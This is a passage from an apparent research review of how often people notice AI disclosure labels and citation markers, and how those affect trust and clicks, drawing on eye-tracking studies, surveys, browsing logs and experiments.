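Participants also looked most at the AI summary, although fewer of them trusted it. Fifteen found the ordinary results more trustworthy, twelve preferred the summary and six gave mixed answers. Eight mentioned the need to check the summary's information. The gap between 15 and 12 is too small to show a general preference, but these answers are another reason not to treat viewing time as a measure of trust.

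### Conditions that make noticing easier

All of these studies are small. Groups of 15 or 20 can reveal a large difference between two designs, but they are too small to give a reliable estimate of how many people miss a disclosure. Most of the participants were also young, and many were highly educated or used AI often. They may recognise an AI label more quickly than other people, or be more used to ignoring it.

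The tasks probably matter more than the sample sizes, because they prompted participants to look at the indicators. Someone scrolling through a feed or asking a chatbot for a recipe isn't prompted in this way. Prajod and colleagues told people to read the disclosure. Mitrevska and colleagues asked after every picture whether AI had made it, so the label looked like a hint. Sun and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every answer, which gave people a reason to look at the stated source.

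The indicators were also easier to see than many real ones. They included a statement above an article, a line between a health question and its answer, and a white box on an otherwise simple picture. None of these researchers measured gaze on a small grey disclaimer under a chat box or on the citation numbers in a chatbot's answer, so the results are more relevant to a prominent label on a news article than to those indicators.

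Each study also took place in a single visit, so none could show how much habituation reduces attention to AI labels over days or weeks. Mitrevska and colleagues showed each person 160 labelled faces in under an hour, enough to look for an early drop in attention, but their results are averages over the whole session.

Instructions, conspicuous labels and short exposure all make people more likely to notice a label, so looking at one under these conditions is weak evidence that they would do so at home. The six of 40 news readers who missed the label are stronger evidence of a problem. A better test would follow people using a chatbot for their own purposes over several weeks and measure their gaze on the disclaimer and each citation marker separately. It would also ask them an unexpected question about what they had seen, because gaze alone cannot show that they noticed it.

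## What people say they noticed

Many researchers ask people directly whether they noticed a label, because an eye tracker cannot show whether it registered. Experimenters call this question a manipulation check, because it tests whether participants registered what differed between the groups. Pollsters ask the public broader questions, such as whether they look for AI labels or open the sources of an answer. In experiments, the share of people who report noticing a label ranges from about a third to nearly everyone. Much of this variation depends on how researchers displayed the label and what they asked about it.

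### A label that was hard to miss

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message of about 100 words on one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. A language model had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model had generated the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

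| Stated author | Believed it | Average rise in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 94.6% | 9.44 |
| Human policy expert | 89.3% | 10.73 |
| None | – | 9.35 |

The messages persuaded people, and the AI label did not reduce the effect. After adjustment for the policy and for people's earlier views, the AI-label group differed from the unlabelled group by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants responded somewhat less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label, but party, education, experience with AI and knowledge of the topic made no clear difference. The label described the AI as an expert, so a plainer one might have had a larger effect.

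The 94.6% comes from a lenient check. Under the rule published with the questionnaire in an earlier version of the paper (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), participants passed if they named the author they had been given, or if they had not wondered who wrote the message until the researchers asked. Someone who paid no attention to the author could therefore pass. In the AI-label group, 29 people failed, or about 5.4%, so the 94.6% seems to include people who passed in this way. Others may have guessed, since 31% of the unlabelled group also thought AI had written the message.

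Noticing a label is also different from believing it. A participant who read that a human expert had written the message, but correctly doubted that claim, failed the check despite having noticed the label.

### Why a feed would give a lower figure

The procedure made the label hard to miss. Participants in the AI group read that they would receive information from an expert AI model. They then picked one of ten numbered models, saw that model's number above the message, and ticked a box to confirm that they had read carefully. They saw only one message, and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed a separate attention check.

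Each label in a feed competes for attention with pictures, captions and other posts, and it may not be on the screen at all. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, found that users often could not see Meta's AI labels until they expanded a post's description. Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of four platforms, recommend showing every label on the content itself because some still appear only in the description.

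A simulated feed could measure how far the rate of noticing labels falls, as long as nothing pointed people towards them. In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), 15 viewers assessed nine posts in a feed designed to display detailed disclosures, so the study cannot show how many people would notice an ordinary label unprompted.

*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that some survey participants who were shown warnings on false headlines said they had seen none, and several who were shown no warnings said they had seen one. It adds that people probably pay more attention in a survey than in a feed.

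### Recall of smaller and larger labels

Far fewer people noticed the label when it was a single sentence under a text. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text attributed it to ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence. Participants rated the text, drafted a message about it to a friend, and then answered whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Of the 383, 159 (41.5%) said yes, and 135 (35%) could name ChatGPT or AI.

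These readers had all passed two attention checks, and the texts were under 200 words. Some may have read the note and forgotten it while writing to their friend. The researchers had also told them the study was about the quality of texts, which may have focused them on the content. Readers with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name AI.

People rarely passed the information on. Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message to their friend, 17 mentioned AI. Even if all 17 were among the roughly half who had seen a note, only about 6% of that half mentioned AI.

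At the other extreme, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label that was hard to miss in a study of 1,500 British adults. All but one group saw the label on a card before talking to a persuasive chatbot, and could not continue for ten seconds. A banner then stayed above and below the messages throughout the conversation. Afterwards, 97.8% of those who had seen this label and no further disclosure recalled it.

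Among participants who were shown no label, 29.5% remembered one. In every group, 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, so asking participants only whom they had talked to would have given a near-perfect result even without a label.

Researchers can correct for false memories if they assume that people who miss a label answer like people who never had one:

share who noticed = (yes with label − yes without label) ÷ (100% − yes without label)

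With this correction, the share who noticed Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's simple label is 97%. For König and colleagues, whose unlabelled group reported a source 6.9% of the time, it is 37%, close to the 35% who could name AI. The correction matters more in the middle of the range. If half of the people who saw a label reported it, and 29.5% of those who saw none also reported one, only 29% would have noticed.

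Political advertisements fall between these extremes. Researchers at New York University showed about a thousand people video advertisements for invented candidates, some with a disclaimer based on state law. As many as 37% did not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen, who led the study, attributes its small effects partly to people missing the labels. But one of the two disclaimers, taken from Michigan's law, said the video had been "manipulated" "by technical means" and did not mention AI. Viewers who read it could correctly report seeing nothing about AI, so the 37% may overstate how many people missed a label.

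| Label and setting | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Card for at least ten seconds, then a constant banner in a chat (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 97.8% recalled it |
| Statement before and above a single message (Gallegos and colleagues) | 94.6% passed the check |
| Disclaimer on a political video (New York University) | At least 63% recalled wording about AI |
| One sentence below a short text (König and colleagues) | 35% named AI |

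The order is what one would expect from size and placement, but the experiments also differed in participants, questions and delays, so comparisons within a single study are fairer. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that in a test by a political consultants' foundation, many viewers missed a disclaimer in small type, while larger type lowered their trust in the advertisement. The article gives no percentages, and consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers hurt.

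A label's wording and duration also matter. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the research company MediaScience tested labels on a video advertisement with 900 Americans. Awareness that AI had made the advertisement rose by 36% with text that stayed on screen throughout, and by 28% with text in the first three seconds. An icon shown throughout had the smallest effect. Awareness is only an indirect measure of whether viewers noticed the label, because they can also recognise AI from the pictures.

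### What happens when researchers drop people who missed the label

A label that most people overlook can seem useless even if it affects those who read it. Suppose a label does nothing to people who miss it. Then:

average effect on everyone shown the label = share who noticed × effect on those who noticed

König and colleagues' participants rated the labelled texts 5.21 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the unlabelled ones 5.38, a difference that was not statistically significant. If only 35% noticed the note, a true gap of 0.17 would mean a drop of about half a point among those who did. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the note affects someone who reads it. The other two experiments, which also found no effect, are more informative because nearly everyone in them knew what the label stated. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out a change in persuasion of more than 3.7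 points on a 100-point scale.

When some people miss a label, its average effect understates its effect on those who noticed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey of 3,861 British adults in which an AI label at the foot of a news article lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, averaged over everyone assigned to see it. If half of them had missed it, the drop among the rest would have been about 0.33 points.

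Removing everyone who failed the check and comparing the rest with the unlabelled group can mislead, because people who notice labels differ from people who don't, and nobody can tell which members of the unlabelled group would have noticed one. In König and colleagues' data, participants who noticed the note rated their willingness to share the text at 3.34 out of 7, compared with 3.83 for those who missed it. But the labelled group as a whole averaged 3.65 and the unlabelled group 3.61, so the note itself had no visible effect. More likely, readers who notice such a note are also less willing to share nutrition advice.

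Gallegos and colleagues analysed their data with and without 29 people from the AI-label group and 57 from the human-label group, keeping everyone in the unlabelled group both times. Dropping those people widened the gap in persuasion between the AI and human labels from 1.04 to 1.82 points, close to statistical significance. Failed labels explain only a small part of that increase. Even if all 86 people had believed the opposite of their label, correcting for this would raise the gap to only about 1.2 points. The rest of the increase is probably due to which people were dropped. For instance, people who suspected that AI had written a supposedly human message may have been harder to persuade, and dropping them would raise the human-label average. The gap between the AI-label and unlabelled groups stayed near zero.

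Excluding people is less of a concern in Prajod and colleagues' eye-tracking study, which dropped three readers from each group because they had missed a disclosure they were told to read. In general, comparing everyone as originally assigned is safest. Dividing the difference between the groups by the share who noticed the label estimates its effect on those people while preserving the random assignment, as long as the label doesn't affect people who didn't notice it.

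### What the public says about labels and sources

Surveys of the public ask about habits rather than a particular label. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Labels could help, but only 30% of people in a 2026 survey by the technology site CNET said they look for them.

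More people say they use citation links, at least some of the time. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six countries, about a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports similar figures from an Ipsos survey for British publishers. In that survey, 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google results page with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search.

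These are statements about what people would do or think they usually do, and recorded clicks are much rarer. But people may notice a source without clicking on it. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of users felt no need to click on a source they completely distrusted, and about the same share felt no need to click on one they completely trusted. Both groups must have noticed which source it was, or at least imagined noticing it.

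Reeves argues that regular use makes people complacent. About a quarter of those who used AI Mode once a month ended their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. The survey can't show that regular use caused the difference, because people who are satisfied with AI answers may use them more.

### How people say they check AI answers

In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public-service advertising, surveyed a sample of 1,503 people that matched the United States census on age, gender, race, region and income. They asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI output, and received 890 usable answers. Three quarters of these respondents said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. The true rates are probably lower, because the preceding questions had asked how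 often AI makes mistakes and what kinds.

A quarter of those who answered said they compared the output with other sources, usually through a search engine, and some opened the links the AI had provided. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches absurd mistakes but misses plausible ones, which are more likely to mislead. Some people checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system, the kind of complacency Reeves describes.

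Users of generative AI were about as aware of its mistakes as non-users, although they have had far more chances to see a disclaimer. This may suggest that disclaimers add little to what people already know, but the evidence is weak because users also form their views from experience, and people who are worried about errors may avoid AI altogether.

Kelley and colleagues also had people mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" received four favourable marks for every unfavourable one. The vaguer "but AI can make mistakes" received 1.5, which is still more favourable than unfavourable. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings, explain how to check a result, and keep frequent reminders for new users. However, the exercise didn't test repetition, because respondents judged sample notices in a single survey rather than seeing the same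 line after every answer.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to what they will notice. In MediaScience's test, 42% of viewers preferred the icon, the label that raised their awareness of AI the least.

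## What records of clicks and replies show

Browsing records show that people click through to the sources of AI answers in search results far less often than they say they do. About a third of people who have seen these answers say they always or often click through. The records don't depend on memory, and they cover ordinary use on a larger scale than any eye-tracking study could.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

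Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written summaries that appear on some search results pages, usually at the top, with links to their sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center report how 900 American adults used them in March 2025. The adults belonged to a panel recruited by postal address to resemble the population, and all had installed software that tracked their browsing. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, from 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of the searches produced an Overview.

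The software recorded the address of each page but not its content, so in April the researchers repeated the searches and saved the results, including up to three of the sources cited in each Overview. They then compared those links with the page each person had opened next.

| What people did next | Overview | No Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
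| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again, or went to a site not linked on the page | about 65% | about 69% |

The gap between 8% and 15% could arise even if the Overviews had no effect. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced an Overview, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when a war ended may need only a date, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its site.

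To account for this, Chapekis and colleagues used a regression to estimate the odds that a person clicks an ordinary result, based on whether an Overview appeared, the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The model also gives each of 647 panelists their own baseline, so that a few people who click on everything don't distort the comparison. For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when an Overview appeared, and the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high. The gap in clicks narrowed slightly with each extra word. The regression can't rule out the effects of other differences between the searches, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

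The 1% figure has its own problems. Google may have shown an Overview in April for a search that had none in March, or cited different pages. This probably makes the rate look too low, but not by much. Even if half the pages counted as having an Overview had shown none in March, the rate on the other half would be only 2%. The researchers also matched only the first three cited links, the most a desktop page displayed without a further click, so they missed some clicks on later sources. But when a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the Overview, which makes the rate look too high.

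Phones complicate the 1% figure more seriously. The figure combines all the devices the panel used, and a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", so some people who didn't click a source never had one on their screen.

Google rejected the findings. A spokesperson told MediaPost that the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed query-set that is not representative of Search traffic". The company's head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that people who did click were less likely to come straight back, but she gave no figures. Her claim about the total could be true even if Overviews halve the clicks per search, provided people search more. Neither statement includes a rate for clicks on cited sources that could be compared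 with the 1%.

### Removing the summaries

A later experiment tested cause and effect directly. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 participants chosen at random, the extension deleted every Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest were assigned to Google's AI Mode, but so many of them quit or found ways around it that their results are only suggestive.

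Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites when they saw the Overview and 0.61 when the extension removed it. On the remaining searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked about equally often. This is good evidence that Overviews reduce clicks, at least on desktop computers. The reduction came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page.

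The experiment is also relevant to Google's reply, because removing the Overviews made no clear difference to how often people searched, although two weeks is too short to reveal a gradual change in habits. In a later article about the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through stayed on the websites about as long with Overviews as without them. They therefore found no sign of the higher-quality clicks that Reid described.

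According to that article, citations inside Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. That comes to about three clicks for every 100 searches with an Overview if the 8% refers to clicks on those pages only, or about ten if it refers to clicks on all results pages. Both rates are higher than Pew's 1%, as one would expect on desktop screens, where the sources are visible from the start. Agarwal and Sen also counted every click, while Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page a person opened.

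At the end of the two weeks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any changes to their search pages. In both groups, more than 95% said no or were unsure, even though one group had lost the Overviews and their citations. Most searches produce no Overview, which makes a missing one easy to overlook. Even so, the result fits the browser research, in which bank customers carried on when the padlock disappeared.

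### How a rare click fits with what people say

Part of the apparent contradiction between a click rate of 1% and the surveys arises because surveys count people, while logs count occasions. Someone who opens a source once a month can truthfully say that they sometimes click, but they add very little to the click rate.

Pew Research Center gives enough detail for a rough conversion. Of the 900 panelists, 58%, or about 520, made at least one search that produced an Overview. They made 12,593 such searches between them, or about 24 each. If every search carried the same 1% chance of a click on a cited source, then:

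share of people who click at least once = 1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁴ ≈ 21%

About one person in five would open a cited source at least once during the month.

This assumes that everyone sees the same number of Overviews and is equally likely to click, and that one click doesn't make another more or less likely. But people differ a lot. In the regression by Chapekis and colleagues, a person one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking an ordinary result. If people differ as much in how often they click cited sources, the clicks come from fewer people. Suppose a tenth of the panelists clicked a cited source in 10% of the Overviews they saw and the rest never clicked. The overall rate would still be 1%, but only about 9% of panelists would click during the month.

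The 1% is rounded, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the estimate between 11% and 30% of people. It is also a rate per visit, and people sometimes return to the same results page. If they returned to pages with an Overview as often as to other pages, each person made about 32 visits instead of 24, and the estimate rises to 27%.

Even after these adjustments, the survey answers overstate how often people click. Suppose a third of people click often, and "often" means only one time in four. If they search as much as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks on about 8% of visits. The survey covered six countries and the browsing data only one, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap between this estimate and the browsing data. People probably remember the times they opened a source better than the many times they didn't.

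### People with a reason to check

Many Google searches are trivial, so a low click rate may mean only that the answer didn't matter much. Two other sets of records come from people who had more reason to look at sources.

Ouyang and Narechania compared how nine AI assistants display references, and also asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine. The students read answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers didn't mention references to them, but recorded when they pointed at or clicked on one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking.

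The paper's description doesn't make clear whether these percentages are shares of references or of answers, so it is hard to judge how low they are. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so opening 12% of them would mean checking about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If the figure instead means that users opened a reference on 12% of answers, they checked about one answer in eight.

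The students' average satisfaction ratings were usually above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references. Ouyang and Narechania suggest that people accept an answer because it sounds plausible. That may be right, but a student who already knows why leaves change colour can judge the answer without a source. The study had only 12 participants, so it is better evidence that people can skip the references, even when asked to judge accuracy, than of how often they do.

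In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026), the Allen Institute for AI released records of 258,935 queries to Asta, its AI research assistant, from February to August 2025. Asta had two tools. PaperFinder returned a ranked list of papers with a short note on why each was relevant. ScholarQA wrote a report in sections, with citation markers in the text. Clicking a marker opened a card with excerpts from the cited paper and a link to its page.

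| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google pages with an Overview (Chapekis and colleagues) | Visits followed by a click on a cited source | 1% |
| ScholarQA reports (Haddad and colleagues) | Reports with a click through to a paper's page | about 4–5.5% |
| ChatGPT answers judged by students (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicks on references | about 12% |
| PaperFinder lists (Haddad and colleagues) | Lists with a click through to a paper's page | at least 15% |

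The rates are higher where people had a professional or assigned reason to look, but still low. PaperFinder's users came to find papers, so a click there is more like choosing a search result than checking a claim. The ScholarQA rate leaves out people who opened a card, read the excerpt and stopped, though they may have checked the claim that way.

Between users' first and fourth queries, the rate of opening citation cards in ScholarQA rose by 27%, while the rate of clicking through to papers in PaperFinder fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues think that ScholarQA users discovered they could check claims by opening the cards, and that PaperFinder users learned they could get what they needed from the list itself. Some of the ScholarQA increase may come from uninterested users leaving early, since people who clicked on papers were more likely to return. Such departures can't explain the PaperFinder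 decline, because they would have raised the click rate. The ScholarQA increase suggests that repeated use doesn't always lead people to ignore citation markers. People may pay more attention to a marker as they learn that it opens something useful, whereas a standing disclaimer tells them nothing new when they see it again.

### What users write back

A chatbot user can ask for a source instead of opening one. Biswas and Lin looked for such requests in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections, one of conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make available.

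A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 cases, the user had responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The model labelled the reply as checking if the user asked for a source or for confirmation, as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. A human reviewer assessed a sample without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels.

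Only 1.33% of the saved answers contained a written-out web address, while 31.9% invoked research, reports or experts, a ratio of about 24 to 1. In a small sample of the phrases that software had identified as invoking such sources, only about two-thirds were correct matches. Adjusting for these errors lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. Part of the remaining gap is due to links missing from the saved text. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers contained a web address, yet Perplexity displayed references in its text when Ouyang and Narechania examined it. The ratio therefore describes the saved text better than it describes what users saw.

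Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. The click records suggest far less scrutiny, but the two measures are hard to compare. The 28.7% figure leaves out everyone who read an answer and left without replying, and it includes people who already knew the answer was wrong. Asking "Are you sure?" also takes less effort than reading a web page, and it sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake. Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers.

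Biswas and Lin also examined whether users scrutinized answers more when they contained uncertainty cues, such as "may be". After adjustment for topic, length, model and position in the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for answers with such cues, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. These differences are small. If ten users checked for every 70 who accepted an answer without a cue, about eleven would check for every 70 who accepted an answer with one.

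The pattern was clearer when people wanted technical help, where hedged answers were associated with 8% more checking and 14% less challenging, relative to accepting. Hedging may lead users to ask a question instead of objecting. When people were looking for information, checking and challenging both rose by 8% with hedged answers.

Nobody assigned the hedges at random, and a chatbot may hedge more on hard questions, where users would query the answer anyway. Users checked and challenged answers with a web address more often than answers without one, perhaps because sceptical users had asked for a source and kept arguing after they got it. Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's reply only slightly better than guessing.

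The conversations don't record clicks, so a user who opened a link, confirmed the claim and moved on to the next question counts as accepting the claim, just like a user who never thought about it.

### Why people who notice a source may not click

The same click rate can reflect very different levels of noticing. If 1% of users open a source, everyone may have noticed the sources, or only 2% may have noticed them and half of those clicked. The click rate sets a minimum for how many users notice the sources, since anyone who deliberately opens one must have seen it, but it sets no useful maximum.

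People in the Ipsos survey mentioned trust or distrust of a familiar site as a reason to leave a source unopened. Users may also have other good reasons. The answer may match what they already know or matter too little to check. Some assistants show a preview when the user points at a marker, and the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study pointed more often than they clicked. Some users prefer to check by running a new search, which Chapekis and colleagues would have recorded as continuing to search Google. PaperFinder's experienced users clicked less but presumably still read the list.

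Users may click a source for reasons other than checking a claim. ScholarQA users clicked through to papers from 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as good and 3.9% of those it rated as poor. If they clicked mainly to investigate doubtful claims, one would expect a higher rate for the poor reports, so many probably just wanted to read more.

A company could narrow the possibilities by logging whether a marker was on the screen, for how long, and whether the user pointed at it, and then asking a random sample of users which sources they had seen. Google and the chatbot companies could do this with far more people than any outside researcher could.

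The click rate still matters for catching errors, whether or not people notice the sources. People usually open an Overview's sources in 1% of visits, so if an Overview misstates a cited page, about 99 visits in 100 will end without the user comparing the two, although some of those users will find the mistake another way.

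## Experiments on citation markers and search indicators

Click records can't show how a citation affects the many people who see it but never open it. Experimenters can find out by giving some people an answer with citations and others the same answer without them. In these experiments, citations have tended to raise trust a little, even when the links were broken or irrelevant. But the one experiment that directly tested whether people accept more wrong answers when they see citations found that they accepted fewer.

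### References and trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search to questions about public issues such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text was the same for everyone, but the presentation varied between groups of about 800. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score.

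| What people saw, compared with a plain AI answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Confidence highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| A description of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| The same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

A gain of 0.09 points is small, less than a tenth of the typical spread between ratings. It is also less certain than it would seem from the number of participants, because the main analysis treats more than 44,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. In a stricter test, Li and Aral reshuffled the groups at random 500 times and found a difference as large as the one for references about 3% of the time. By the same test, the slightly higher trust in ordinary search results could easily be chance.

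Within the reference group, Li and Aral included one bad link in some of the answers. They prepared such versions of seven answers, five with a broken link and two with a link to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower when an answer had a bad link, a difference that could be due to chance. A bad link could still have removed about half of the trust that references added, but there is no evidence that it removed all of it.

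A broken link looks like a working one until someone opens it, and participants seem to have opened few, so the results don't show that people noticed the bad links and didn't mind. Participants who had references made about one more click for every three answers than those who had none, counting clicks anywhere on the page, and spent six seconds longer on each answer. People spent the most time on the first answer they read, but a bad link there did not measurably lower their trust either.

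Google's answer about inflation happened to be faulty. It included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. References still significantly raised trust in this answer, though they made no significant difference on six of the other topics, including vaccines and gun control. Some of this variation may be chance, but references can evidently make an answer more credible to readers even when the source is a poor one.

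### Highlighting in the same experiment

Li and Aral highlighted text in the answers in green and orange to imitate Gemini's double-check feature. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims that other web pages contradicted. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence. Their design can't fully support this, because nobody saw an answer with only green (high-confidence) highlighting. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange (low-confidence) highlighting alone than with both colours. If each version appeared on about half of the answers, orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points compared with a plain answer, and the two colours together hardly changed it. Most of the harm to trust therefore probably came from showing people doubts without any reassurance.

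Lower trust may also have been the right response, since the orange claims were contested. The experiment can't show whether it was, because participants rated whole answers, and someone who doubted only the orange sentence could have given the same rating as someone who dismissed everything. People spent about five seconds less on highlighted answers than on plain ones, so the colours do not seem to have prompted much extra scrutiny.

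### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. The citations were small numbers in brackets, and hovering over one showed the web address of the cited page. Some participants saw citations to relevant pages, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others saw citations to pages chosen at random from those found for other participants' questions.

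People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Li and Aral found no clear difference between good and bad links, but they changed only one link per answer, whereas Ding and colleagues replaced all of them. Random and relevant citations also looked identical until someone hovered over them, so any real difference in ratings must have come from people who checked. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). But 42% of the participants who were shown citations checked at least once, and someone who finds one irrelevant page may trust every later answer less. The difference could also be due to chance, since this analysis, too, treated each person's ratings as independent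 of one another.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues had expected this because they regard checking as a sign of distrust, but the result can't show whether people already doubted an answer when they checked it or began to doubt it afterward. The ratings for random citations hint that checking matters. When people checked these citations, trust averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so there was no sign of the usual gain from adding citations. However, so few answers were checked that the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few tenths of a point.

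ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched for pages to cite, so even the relevant citations were not the basis of the answers. A page on the right subject was enough to support trust, whether or not it confirmed the answer.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Higher trust is harmful only if it leads people to accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested acceptance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Every participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

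The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's. The last two columns are calculated from those rates. The ratio is the appropriate reliance ratio, where 1 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Ratio | Participants' correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 | 44.5% |
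| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, as a good indicator should. Even with sources, people were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a ratio only just above 1. The ratios were low partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants may have agreed with a wrong answer because they already believed it.

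The best presentation also depends on how often the system is right. If people kept the same habits with an assistant that was right nine times in ten, they would answer about 69% of questions correctly with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both, which is the usual chatbot format. However, people would probably learn to accept more of the assistant's answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

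When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer increased participants' trust but made them less likely to agree with it. Their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4. The sources therefore helped participants reject wrong answers, although someone looking only at the questionnaire would have thought the sources were misleading them.

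The sources helped partly because they were all real and relevant and, as far as the researchers could tell, mostly accurate. A person who opened one therefore had a fair chance of discovering that Theta was wrong. In comments at the end, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. Sources that were irrelevant or repeated Theta's mistake would presumably have helped much less.

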